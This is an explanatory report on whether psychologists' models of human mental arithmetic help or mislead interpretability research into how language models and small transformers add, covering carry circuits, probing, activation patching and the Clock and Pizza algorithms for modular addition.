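# Do models of human mental arithmetic mislead research on how language models calculate?

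## How people add, and how researchers look inside a language model

Mental arithmetic is calculation in the head, without paper or a machine. Psychologists explain it with strategy models, which describe the steps a person takes to solve a sum. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also add. They learned a method from training on text, without anyone programming one into them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what language models compute internally, often start from the psychologists' strategies when they study arithmetic. This report is about whether that habit helps or misleads them.

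A person adding 36 and 59 may remember that the answer is 95, count up from 59, turn the sum into 36 + 60 − 1, or add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and go on to the tens. Llama-3, a family of models from Meta that anyone can download and inspect, takes in "36" as one unit, not as a separate 3 and 6. It is not obvious which of the four methods, if any, a researcher should look for inside such a model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, began by asking whether models add in columns, as children learn to, or just memorize sums from their training text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced 36 + 59 through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a method that only partly resembles a human one.

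### Four ways to add

Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, use 5 + 7 to distinguish three of the strategies. Retrieval means recalling the answer, 12, without calculating it. Decomposition replaces the sum with easier ones, here 5 + 5 = 10 and then 10 + 2 = 12. Counting means counting up to the answer, usually from the larger number, here 7, then 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. People can decompose the same sum differently. For 8 + 9, Cragg and colleagues expect adults to favour 8 + 10 − 1, while children may use 8 + 2 + 7, which puts more load on working memory.

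Sums with more than one column can require carrying. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, work through 38 + 26. The units make 8 + 6 = 14, which is too big for one column, so the 4 stays and the 1, called the carry, moves to the tens. The tens then make 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 64. A column's raw sum is its total before any carry is added, so the raw sums here are 14 and 5. A cascading carry occurs when one carry causes another in the next column. In 445 + 555, for example, the carry from the units brings the tens to 10, and the carry from the tens brings the hundreds to 10.

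The strategies differ in the intermediate numbers they produce. For 36 + 59, counting produces 60, 61, 62 and so on, decomposition produces 96, and carrying produces 15 and 1. Retrieval produces no intermediate numbers. Searching a network for one of these strategies means searching for numbers like these.

Psychologists can't directly observe how people calculate. Instead, they time answers, count errors and ask people how they reached their answers. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review by Goettfried and Zamarian (2025), adds eye movements to these measures. Much of the evidence for strategy models comes from two regularities in such data.

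People are slower and less accurate on sums with larger numbers, which is known as the problem-size effect. Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) recount the classic case in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*. The psychologists Groen and Parkman found that first-graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit of the smaller number, as expected if they counted up from the larger one. In adults the figure was about 20 milliseconds, which looked too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults remember the answer. Psychologists still argue over this. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* raises the possibility that adults still count, but that practice has made the counting automatic.

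The other is the carry effect, in which people do worse on sums that need a carry. Both 58 + 36 and 51 + 43 come to 94, but only 58 + 36 needs one. In *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic*, Artemenko and Avcil (2026) gave two-digit additions and subtractions to children, younger adults and people over 60. Problems that needed a carry, or a borrow in subtraction, took about 1.8 seconds longer on average, and the gap was widest in the children. Klein and colleagues saw both effects in the same data, but they also found that response times climbed steadily with the raw sum of the units, whether or not that sum reached 10. By their account, 24 + 37 is easier than 17 + 39, even though both need a carry, because 4 + 7 is less than 7 + 9.

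Self-reports look more direct. In *Give or Take*, adults reported using retrieval for about 63% of additions, counting for 24%, and transformation (another name for decomposition) for 10%. Researchers can sort such reports consistently. The two judges in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* agreed on 97% of problems. This agreement shows that the descriptions are clear, but they could still be wrong. An experimenter can also tell people which strategy to use and time them. In *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic*, which used this method, retrieval was fastest, but the times for counting and decomposition did not differ significantly, so a slow answer alone doesn't show which of those two a person used.

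Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues object, more basically, that a response time or an error rate sums up the whole calculation in one figure and hides the stages in between. To follow the calculation more closely, they had 30 adults point to the answer on a number line while a tablet tracked the finger. The finger moved first towards the larger of the two numbers and then turned towards the result. This turn took longer as the smaller number increased.

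### From characters to an answer

A researcher with access to a language model can record every number inside it and rerun the same sum as often as needed. The difficulty is working out what the numbers represent, because none of them is labelled.

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single digits or groups of digits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compares Gemma and Mistral, which split 147 into 1, 4 and 7, with Llama-3, which keeps it whole. In Llama-3-8B, the small version that many of these experiments use, every whole number from 0 to 1000 has its own token, according to *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026). So "36 + 59 =" becomes four tokens.

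The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). Current language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers have two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the position of the equals sign can receive information about 36 and 59. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes the information within each position, using thousands of neurons, simple units that become more or less active depending on their input. Nikankin and colleagues describe one neuron in Llama-3-8B that is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the next token is chosen from those with the highest scores, which should include 95 if the calculation has worked.

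A language model produces each token in one forward pass, which runs each layer once. If counting up from 59 took one layer per step, 36 + 59 would need 36 layers, but Llama-3-8B has only 32. Yet models do well on sums of this kind in a single pass. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* reports about 99% accuracy on three-digit additions answered in one token, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found at least 98.5% accuracy on simple additions in all four models it tested.

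A language model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. To add 147 and 255, a model with single-digit tokens has to write the 4 of 402 first. But that 4 depends on the units: 7 + 5 makes 12, the carry lifts the tens from 9 to 10, and the tens then send a carry to the hundreds. Column addition starts on the right for this reason. Baeumel and colleagues attribute much of models' trouble with addition to this mismatch.

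Llama-3 outputs the three digits of 402 together as one token, so no digit comes first, but the carries still have to be right by the end of the forward pass. Longer numbers take several tokens, so the model again has to output the leading digits before the later ones. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes 123 and 4, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. This creates a second problem, because the token 123 stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second. Grouping from the right, or using single digits, improves accuracy in the experiments that *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reviews.

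If a model with single-digit tokens handles each column separately, that may just be because its input is already split into digits. *Modular Arithmetic* points out that the same finding is more informative in a model with whole-number tokens, because the network has to split the numbers into digits itself.

A model can also write out its working. Once it has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those tokens become input for the next pass, much as pencil marks help a person, and the steps can follow the schoolbook order. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish this thinking out loud from calculation inside the forward pass. *IGC* describes a language model with a built-in calculator that does the adding. Written working and calculators may both be sensible ways to get a sum right, but they don't show how the network adds in a single pass. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted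 Intelligence* that written working is an unreliable guide to the computation that produced an answer.

### Finding the calculation

Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds at some point in a pass. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a quantity from the network's internal activity. Baeumel and colleagues recorded the activity just as their models were about to produce the first digit of an answer, and trained probes to predict all three digits from it. For 147 + 255, this tests whether a probe can predict the last digit, 2, before the model produces the first, 4. Nikankin and colleagues used probes to locate the whole answer in Llama-3-8B, and could predict it accurately only from the final position, from layer 16 onwards.

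A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the network's activity. The network may never use it. The probe may even compute some of the information itself. For example, given activity that encodes an 8 and a 6, a flexible enough classifier could learn to work out that the column needs a carry.

Activation patching deals with this by replacing part of the network's activity with activity from another input and checking whether the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues ran "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and swapped in the activity of one component from "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. If 158 becomes less likely or 38 more likely, that component affects the answer. They tested each component at each position and found that the MLPs mattered most. Only a few attention heads (the separate units inside an attention layer) had much effect, and each copied information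 from a single number or from the operator to the final position.

The components that matter make up a circuit, a subset of the network that carries out a given task. For "226 − 68 =", the circuit consists of those few heads, which bring 226, the minus sign and 68 to the equals sign, and of MLPs, the later of which raise the score of 158. To check a proposed circuit, researchers measure its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces on its own. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over many sums. They then looked at the score of the correct answer as a fraction of the highest score any token received, and computed

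faithfulness = (C − N) / (W − N)

where C is that fraction with only the circuit working normally, N is the fraction with every component averaged out, and W is the fraction for the whole model, which is 1 whenever the model answers correctly. If N were 0.5 and C were 0.98, faithfulness would be 0.96.

The reported value is 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This is high, but it covers only problems the model already got right. It also shows where the calculation happens but not how it works, since a circuit that retrieved answers and one that carried digits could both score 0.96.

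### What "the same strategy" can mean

Suppose someone reports that a model adds 36 and 59 the way a person does. That could be any of these claims:

1. Same function. Given the same sums, the model and the person produce the same answers.
2. Same intermediate quantities. On the way to 95 the model computes and uses numbers that a person would also use, such as the raw sum 15 and the carry 1, or the 96 of 36 + 60 − 1.
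3. Same steps in the same order. The model adds the units, then passes on the carry, then adds the tens.

Showing that a model computes the same function as a person, uses the same quantities, or follows the same steps takes different evidence in each case. An accuracy test is enough to show the same function, and a pocket calculator passes it. To show the same quantities, a researcher needs a probe that finds an intermediate value, such as 15, and a patching experiment in which changing that value changes the answer. To show the same steps, the researcher must also show that the carry is computed from the units and then used in the tens. A network that computed the raw sums of both columns at once and combined them at the end would use the same quantities as a person but follow different steps.

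Richardson and colleagues explain that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. They connect this distinction to the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate what a system computes from how it computes it and from what it is made of. The teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives Marr's example of a cash register. Its function is addition, its algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry, and its hardware is wires and transistors. Systems that share intermediate quantities fall somewhere between weak and strong equivalence.

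Richardson and colleagues think that Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a transformer. It is also hard to apply in practice because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, neural networks blur the line between algorithm and hardware, so researchers have no program from which to read the steps.

People don't all add in the same way. For 519 + 461, Goettfried and Zamarian describe one strategy that starts with the units and another that starts with the hundreds, and people use both. A network that started with the hundreds would differ from the schoolbook method but match some people, so a claim that a network follows the same steps as people has to specify which human strategy it means.

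## The case for starting from human strategies

Language models learn from text written by people, who write numbers in base 10. Much of that text comes from people who got their answers by carrying, so a network could plausibly learn part of the method as well as the answers. Some interpretability work already relies on a weaker version of this argument. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes numbers inside a model by their positions on circles, like hands on clock faces, and justifies its choice of circles partly on the grounds that numbers in training text are usually written in base 10.

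A second reason comes from arithmetic itself. Number the columns from the right, call the two digits in column i aᵢ and bᵢ, and call the carry into that column cᵢ. Then

answer digit in column i = last digit of (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ)

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

These equations hold for every sum, whether a person or a machine does it. The tens digit of 36 + 53 is 8 and that of 36 + 59 is 9, although the tens digits being added are the same. Any exact method has to produce that difference. A large enough table of memorized sums would do so without computing a carry. But two five-digit numbers can form 10 billion different sums, too many for a small network to store, so it has to use the digits on the right to work out the same information a carry would provide.

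Researchers also need a way to narrow their search, because a network with millions of parameters could add in more ways than anyone can test. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, point out that if researchers know one exact method, and which sums are hardest for it, they can design tests that a proposed explanation could fail. This works even if the network uses a different method. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* argues more broadly for borrowing from cognitive science, which has spent about 70 years trying to understand systems whose workings nobody designed or wrote down.

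In its strongest form, the argument is that human strategies can help researchers decide which sums to compare and which quantities to look for, even if those strategies only partly match how networks add.

### Column addition in a one-layer network

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, put this approach into practice. They trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, with a separate token for each digit. It saw 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it couldn't have relied on memory. To analyse it, they split column addition into subtasks:

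- Base add: add the two digits in a column and keep only the last digit of the total, so 8 + 6 gives 4.
- Make carry: check whether the two digits reach 10 by themselves.
- Make sum 9: check whether they come to exactly 9.
- Use carry: add the carry from the column on the right.
- Use sum 9: pass a carry on through a column whose digits come to 9.

The number 9 gets its own subtasks because a column that comes to 9 makes no carry by itself but does make one if a carry arrives. The sum 445 + 555 = 1000 has two such columns:

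| Column | Digits | Base add | Make carry | Make sum 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | no | yes |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 9 | no | yes |
| Units | 5 + 5 | 0 | yes | no |

A person who starts on the right never has to look back more than one column, but the network starts with the thousands digit, which depends on the units digit three columns away.

According to Quirke and Barez, the network uses only three columns to compute each answer digit. One attention head does base add in the digit's own column, another checks the next column to the right for a carry or a sum of 9, and a third checks for a carry one column further on. The MLP then combines the results. Quirke and Barez suggest that it has memorized the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, though they didn't test this. Three columns are enough for 45 + 55 = 100. But for the thousands digit of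 445 + 555, the hundreds digits sum to 9 and the tens digits don't produce a carry on their own, so the network writes 0. Working through their pseudocode by hand gives 0000 instead of 1000.

Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would get sums of this kind wrong, then confirmed that it had high loss on them. This is a good result for the human decomposition, since random testing could easily have missed such rare sums. But they write that the network "can't use the human process", because it has to produce the highest digit first.

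They also tested each head separately by replacing its output with its average output. On sums without carries, removing either of the heads that detect carries raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while removing the base-add head raised it to 3.7. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit, so 0.05 corresponds to about 95% and 3.7 to about 2%.

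### A carry with three values

In their follow-up, Quirke and colleagues studied 46 small models, most with two or three layers. They filled 60% of the training data with difficult cases such as cascading carries, and 29 of the models made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. The earlier account described a yes-or-no carry for each column, but the accurate models that could add used three values: 1 if the column's digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and "uncertain" if they sum to 9.

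With these three values, a network can work from left to right and still get the exact answer. In 445 + 555, the hundreds are uncertain, so whether they carry depends on the tens. The tens are uncertain too, so the result depends on the units, which carry 1. The network can then write the leading 1. No school teaches addition this way, but the method still uses column sums and something very close to a carry.

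The evidence for this account is strong. In the four models that Quirke and colleagues studied most closely, a patch that changed only the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digit that depended on it. In a five-digit model, keeping 48 of 152 components working normally and averaging out the rest preserved 94% of the original accuracy, while keeping a random set of 48 preserved none. These tests show that the networks compute and use some of the same intermediate quantities as a person doing column addition, but in a different order.

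Quirke and colleagues describe their algorithm as an attempt to explain structure they had found, "not a template imposed on it". But they kept base add from the earlier list, and their three-valued carry is a corrected version of make carry. The human decomposition was useful because they were willing to change it. They also report that the older one-layer model answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. The older pseudocode gives 0001 for this sum, so the original analysis identified the right kind of difficult sum but not the model's actual mistake.

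### A stronger claim about likeness

In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) used the study by Quirke and Barez as a template for studying multiplication. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the work to addition and division. They argue, more boldly than before, that transformers show learning patterns similar to those of human learners, and suggest that the two may share cognitive processes in arithmetic.

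The researchers trained one-layer transformers from scratch on 5,000 batches of 64 problems and tested them on 10,000 new ones. During training on five-digit addition, they tracked the loss for each answer digit and found that the network learned the units digit much faster than the others. They then sorted the sums into those that need only base add, those that use a carry, and those that use a carry and pass one on. The loss fell fastest on the base-add sums and was noisiest on the sums that pass a carry on.

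Qiu and colleagues also mapped which digits each attention head drew on. The heads moved across the two numbers from left to right, with separate heads for base add and for carries. Each head concentrated on three neighbouring digits, which they consider too few to handle a cascading carry.

Their accuracy figures don't fit that explanation well. In a random five-digit addition, the digits in a given column sum to exactly 9 10% of the time, and to 10 or more, without a carry from the right, 45% of the time. A carry that passes through two consecutive columns that each sum to 9 can start in any of three columns, so about 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35% of additions contain one. A network that used only three columns for each answer digit would get these wrong and score about 98.7%. Quirke and colleagues report 99% for the original one-layer model, which is close, but Qiu and colleagues report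 99.9% with three heads and 100% with four. Either their networks get information from further to the right than the attention maps suggest, or their test had fewer of these additions than random sampling should give.

The rest of their evidence comes from training aids. They tried three changes that they link to human learning: reversing the answer digits, so that the network starts with the units as a person would; writing out the working; and adding layers, which they compare to greater cognitive capacity. When a number of several digits was multiplied by a single digit, reversal raised the accuracy of a three-head network from 89.8% to 99.8%. When both numbers had several digits, the unaided network failed almost completely. The accuracies, in percent, were:

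| Change to the one-layer network | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Reversed answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| More layers | 79.1 | 65.1 |
| Worked steps | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| Reversed answer and more layers | 99.9 | 30.1 |
| Reversed answer and worked steps | 99.6 | not reported |
| More layers and worked steps | 99.3 | 100 |
| All three | 100 | not reported |

These are large gains. They don't include addition, for which Qiu and colleagues report no results with reversed answers, worked steps or extra layers.

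### What the order of learning can show

Qiu and colleagues chose their subtasks before they looked at the learning curves. They write that they are "imitating the strategy humans adopt", assert that the transformer uses these subtasks, and then sort the data by subtask. But sums sorted this way give separate curves for any network, including one that never computes a carry.

It is also unsurprising that the curves fall in order of difficulty. A digit that needs a carry is the base-add digit plus one, so a network can hardly get it right reliably without the information that base add requires. The easier cases were also more common. In Quirke and Barez's training data, 61% of questions needed only base add, 33% also needed a carry, and 6% needed a carry to pass through a 9. A network that simply learned common patterns before rare ones would show the same order.

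In multiplication, the highest digit of the answer comes last in the schoolbook method but depends directly on only one pair of digits, so the order in which a model learns the digits can show whether it follows the schoolbook order or the difficulty of each digit. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports on a transformer that multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers. It learned the highest and lowest digits of the answer first, then worked inwards to the middle digits, which draw on up to four pairs of digits plus the largest carries. The number of inputs to each digit, rather than the human procedure, explains this order.

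Networks can also learn the digits in the opposite order. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last. They did the same when adding two numbers, and when the answer was written in reverse, with the units first. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) likewise found that a transformer trained on reversed answers learned the leading digit first. Qiu and colleagues' network learned the units fastest, so the order evidently depends on the set-up.

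Zhao and colleagues explain their result by what a network can learn from one digit at a time. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the total is likely to be large, so that 9 helps predict the total's first digit. The number's units digit, taken alone, doesn't help predict the total's units digit, because the other three units digits are random. In the lower columns, an input digit helps predict the answer digit only when the carry from that column into the next is also known. The network therefore starts with the top digit and works down. To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of the training answers with a random one. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits at all, with error rates near the 90% expected from guessing. A child who adds from the right could still work out the units, tens and hundreds of such sums.

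### Why the same aid can help for different reasons

Reversal helps people and networks for partly different reasons. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) explains that it helps networks because, when both the numbers and the answer are reversed, carries run in the direction in which the network generates tokens. Each digit it has written is then available as input for the next. This would be true even if people had never learned to add from the right. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) also found that reversal and worked steps improve accuracy and reduce the amount of training data needed. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, networks learned more slowly with reversed answers.

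Reversal cut the deeper network's accuracy on division from 65.1% to 30.1%. Qiu and colleagues count this as agreement with human experience, since people start long division with the highest digits. But each digit of a quotient depends on the remainder left by the digits before it, so people and networks both have a reason to start on the left, even if they otherwise calculate differently.

People don't always add from right to left. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) used GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry occurs. For 445 + 555, it produces 9, then 99, then corrects this to 1000. They trained a small, 86-million-parameter model on 90,000 problems with the steps written out this way, and it solved more than 80% of new problems. So a human method can be a good guide to training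 a model. But if adding from the right and adding from the left both count as human, an improvement from training on either method is weak evidence that a network calculates like a person.

The other two aids are even less specific, since both would help with many methods. Extra layers give a network more steps in which to calculate, and written working splits one hard prediction into several easy ones.

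### The evidence from attention heads

A defender of the human decomposition can reply that this criticism leaves out the best evidence, the experiments on attention heads. If easy sums just came first, there would be no reason for one head to matter for base add and another for carries. Quirke and Barez found such a division in addition. Qiu and colleagues found one in multiplication by a single digit, where removing one head raised the loss on carries from 0.001 to 7.8 and removing another raised the loss on the basic product from almost nothing to 5.6.

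This is a fair reply, and learning curves alone couldn't have supplied it. But the division of labour between heads is less clean than it sounds. Removing either of the other two heads also raised the loss on carries, to 0.98 and 1.26. Qiu and colleagues call these effects minor, but a loss of 1.26 means the probability of the correct digit fell to roughly 28%. Both teams also chose the number of heads that gave the clearest separation. Quirke and Barez's model could add with two heads or with four, but with two, single heads handled several tasks, and with four, two heads appeared to share a single task.

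Later work by Quirke and colleagues strengthens the reply. They found the same subtasks in all 27 accurate models that could add, although the heads that carried them out varied and some subtasks were split between two heads. The evidence is therefore stronger for distinct subtasks than for one head per subtask.

None of this supports the argument from human text, because Quirke and Barez, Quirke and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues all trained their small networks from scratch on generated sums, which contain no human text. Any similarity to column addition must come from the structure of base-10 sums and how the training data presented them. Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing the influence of text. They used Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on a large body of writing, and it still learned the highest digits first when they trained it further on addition.

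The evidence is thinner for larger models. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found that small transformers mostly add the columns in one layer and handle the carries in the next, but offered only suggestive evidence that three models with seven billion parameters do the same. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) drew on human step-by-step addition and found carries in Llama-3-8B, but only with probes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) questions whether the addition circuits found so far reflect what models do, because some of them account poorly for carries. Quirke and colleagues have the strongest evidence, but they do not claim that their findings transfer to frontier models.

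## The case against: networks find methods that people would not guess

People can keep only a few numbers in mind, so they use methods such as column addition, which splits a long sum into several short ones and leaves a single digit to remember between them. A transformer has different limits. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model released in 2021, uses 4,096 numbers for each token and updates them all at once in every layer. It doesn't need to keep only a few numbers in memory or finish the units before starting on the tens. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the error, which could produce a method that no person would use.

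If that is right, a researcher who looks for carries may miss the real method. Worse, they may find carries anyway, since a probe can detect a quantity that the network never uses. The small networks that Quirke and colleagues studied do use something like a carry, but their input was already split into digits, so this result doesn't settle whether language models use carries.

### Arguments from bias and from training

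Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue more generally that research on language models relies too heavily on human analogies. They used a small language model to find sentences about a system, network or model in which "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". Among computer science abstracts that mention large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. In a separate collection of language-processing papers, interpretability was among the three topics with the highest rates.

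These figures measure wording, and a researcher who writes that a model "knows" a sum can still discover that it adds by some inhuman method. More relevantly, Ibrahim and Cheng question the assumption that human-like approaches work best for models. One of their examples is a system that reasons by feeding its internal activity back into itself, without turning each step into words. But they don't discuss arithmetic circuits, and they don't want to abolish human analogies, asking instead for "a both-and, rather than an either-or approach".

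In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) propose starting instead from the problem a system developed to solve. Their example is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and has to find them months later. A biologist who knows this would expect the bird to have a good spatial memory, and it does outperform the scrub jay, which depends much less on buried seeds. A language model's problem is to predict the next token of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better on common tasks and common answers, even where frequency should make no difference.

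Their arithmetic examples support this. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which gives 622.4. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Both problems take one multiplication and one addition, so a strategy model that counts steps would not obviously predict a difference. But the first is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is very common on the internet.

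Counting gave a similar result. GPT-4's accuracy at counting the words in a list had a correlation of 0.84 with how common the correct number is in web text, and of 0.70 with its size. To keep the average size the same, McCoy and colleagues also compared numbers that are much more common than their neighbours with the neighbours themselves. Accuracy was much higher for the common numbers. Someone who knew only about the problem-size effect would have predicted that size mattered but missed frequency, the stronger predictor.

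GPT-4 is an old model, and McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some problems are harder for such models, not that they are impossible. The bigger limitation is that this kind of reasoning predicts when a model will fail but explains little about how it calculates. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the general point that a training objective reveals little about how a model meets it, so researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out how it adds.

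### Addition as rotation

The best-known surprise came from modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. A person would probably do 60 + 70 by making 130 and subtracting 113, which leaves 17.

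The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no indication that 61 comes after 60. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized them, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

The trained network represents each number a as an angle on a circle, 2πka/113 in radians. The whole number k sets the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network stores the angle as its cosine and sine. Its attention and MLP layers then combine the angles x and y of the two numbers, using identities from school trigonometry:

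cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives the angle for a + b. The network never has to produce 130 or compare it with 113, because a full turn of the circle changes nothing. It then gives every possible answer c a score. With p for the modulus and the weights of the different frequencies left out, that score is

score(c) = the sum, over the frequencies k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

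Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and suppose the network uses the frequencies 1 and 2:

| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding the second raises the lead to 1.60, because wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on the other. Modulo 113, a wrong answer would score 0.998 on a single frequency, against 1 for the right answer, so a network needs several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

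The evidence for this method, later named the Clock algorithm, is unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

The reason training produces such methods is also fairly clear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an explanation that does not involve human arithmetic, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours whichever circuit is more efficient. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without such a penalty.

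Still, this example favours the critics. Modular addition is circular by definition, so a mathematician might well have guessed that the method would involve angles, and anyone who can read a clock knows the basic idea. The psychologists' list of strategies would have been a poor guide here, but modular addition wraps round, unlike ordinary addition, and the list wasn't written for that.

### The Pizza algorithm

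Networks trained on modular addition do not always use the Clock algorithm, so researchers could not safely treat it as the new standard. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method, which also starts by putting the numbers on a circle but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

On an ordinary clock face, take 10 + 3. The point halfway between 10 o'clock and 3 o'clock lies inside the circle, in the direction of half past twelve. Doubling that angle gives 1 o'clock, the right answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the network in effect checks which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. For a single frequency, the two methods give these scores:

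Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 1 + 2 on the clock face it is 0.97, so the signal is strong. For 10 + 3 it is 0.26. For 10 + 4 it is zero, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks that use this method compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are far apart on one may be close together on another. In one such network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

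The factor also provides a way to test which method a network uses. Under Pizza, but not Clock, the network's confidence in the right answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues applied this test to a transformer whose attention they had fixed so that it couldn't vary with the input. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the transformer's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

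"The Clock and the Pizza" attributes the difference to the operations each algorithm needs. Clock has to multiply quantities from the two numbers, which attention can do, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute. Networks with stronger attention tended towards Clock, and those that relied more on their MLPs tended towards Pizza. This supports the critics' main idea that the method follows from the operations a network has available.

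Networks trained on the same task can also learn different methods, which makes them harder to use as an example. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers on circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain. All these networks reached perfect accuracy, so testing their answers could not have distinguished their methods.

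*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains more of how the circular solution forms, using a network with 512 neurons that added modulo 23. Several frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and the random starting weights determine which one remains. Single neurons give noisy answers, but the noise cancels when the network adds up hundreds of them. This method suits a machine with many unreliable parts working in parallel, but would not help a person calculating with a pencil.

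Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found weights that jump between a high and a low value, like a square wave, whereas Nanda and colleagues had found smooth cosines. Swaroop also trained networks on data with 30% wrong answers, and they got only 0.4% of new sums right, which is worse than guessing. When Swaroop measured the frequency and position of each neuron's wave and replaced its weights with clean waves, accuracy rose to 95.8%, so the networks had already learned most of the method even though their answers didn't show it.

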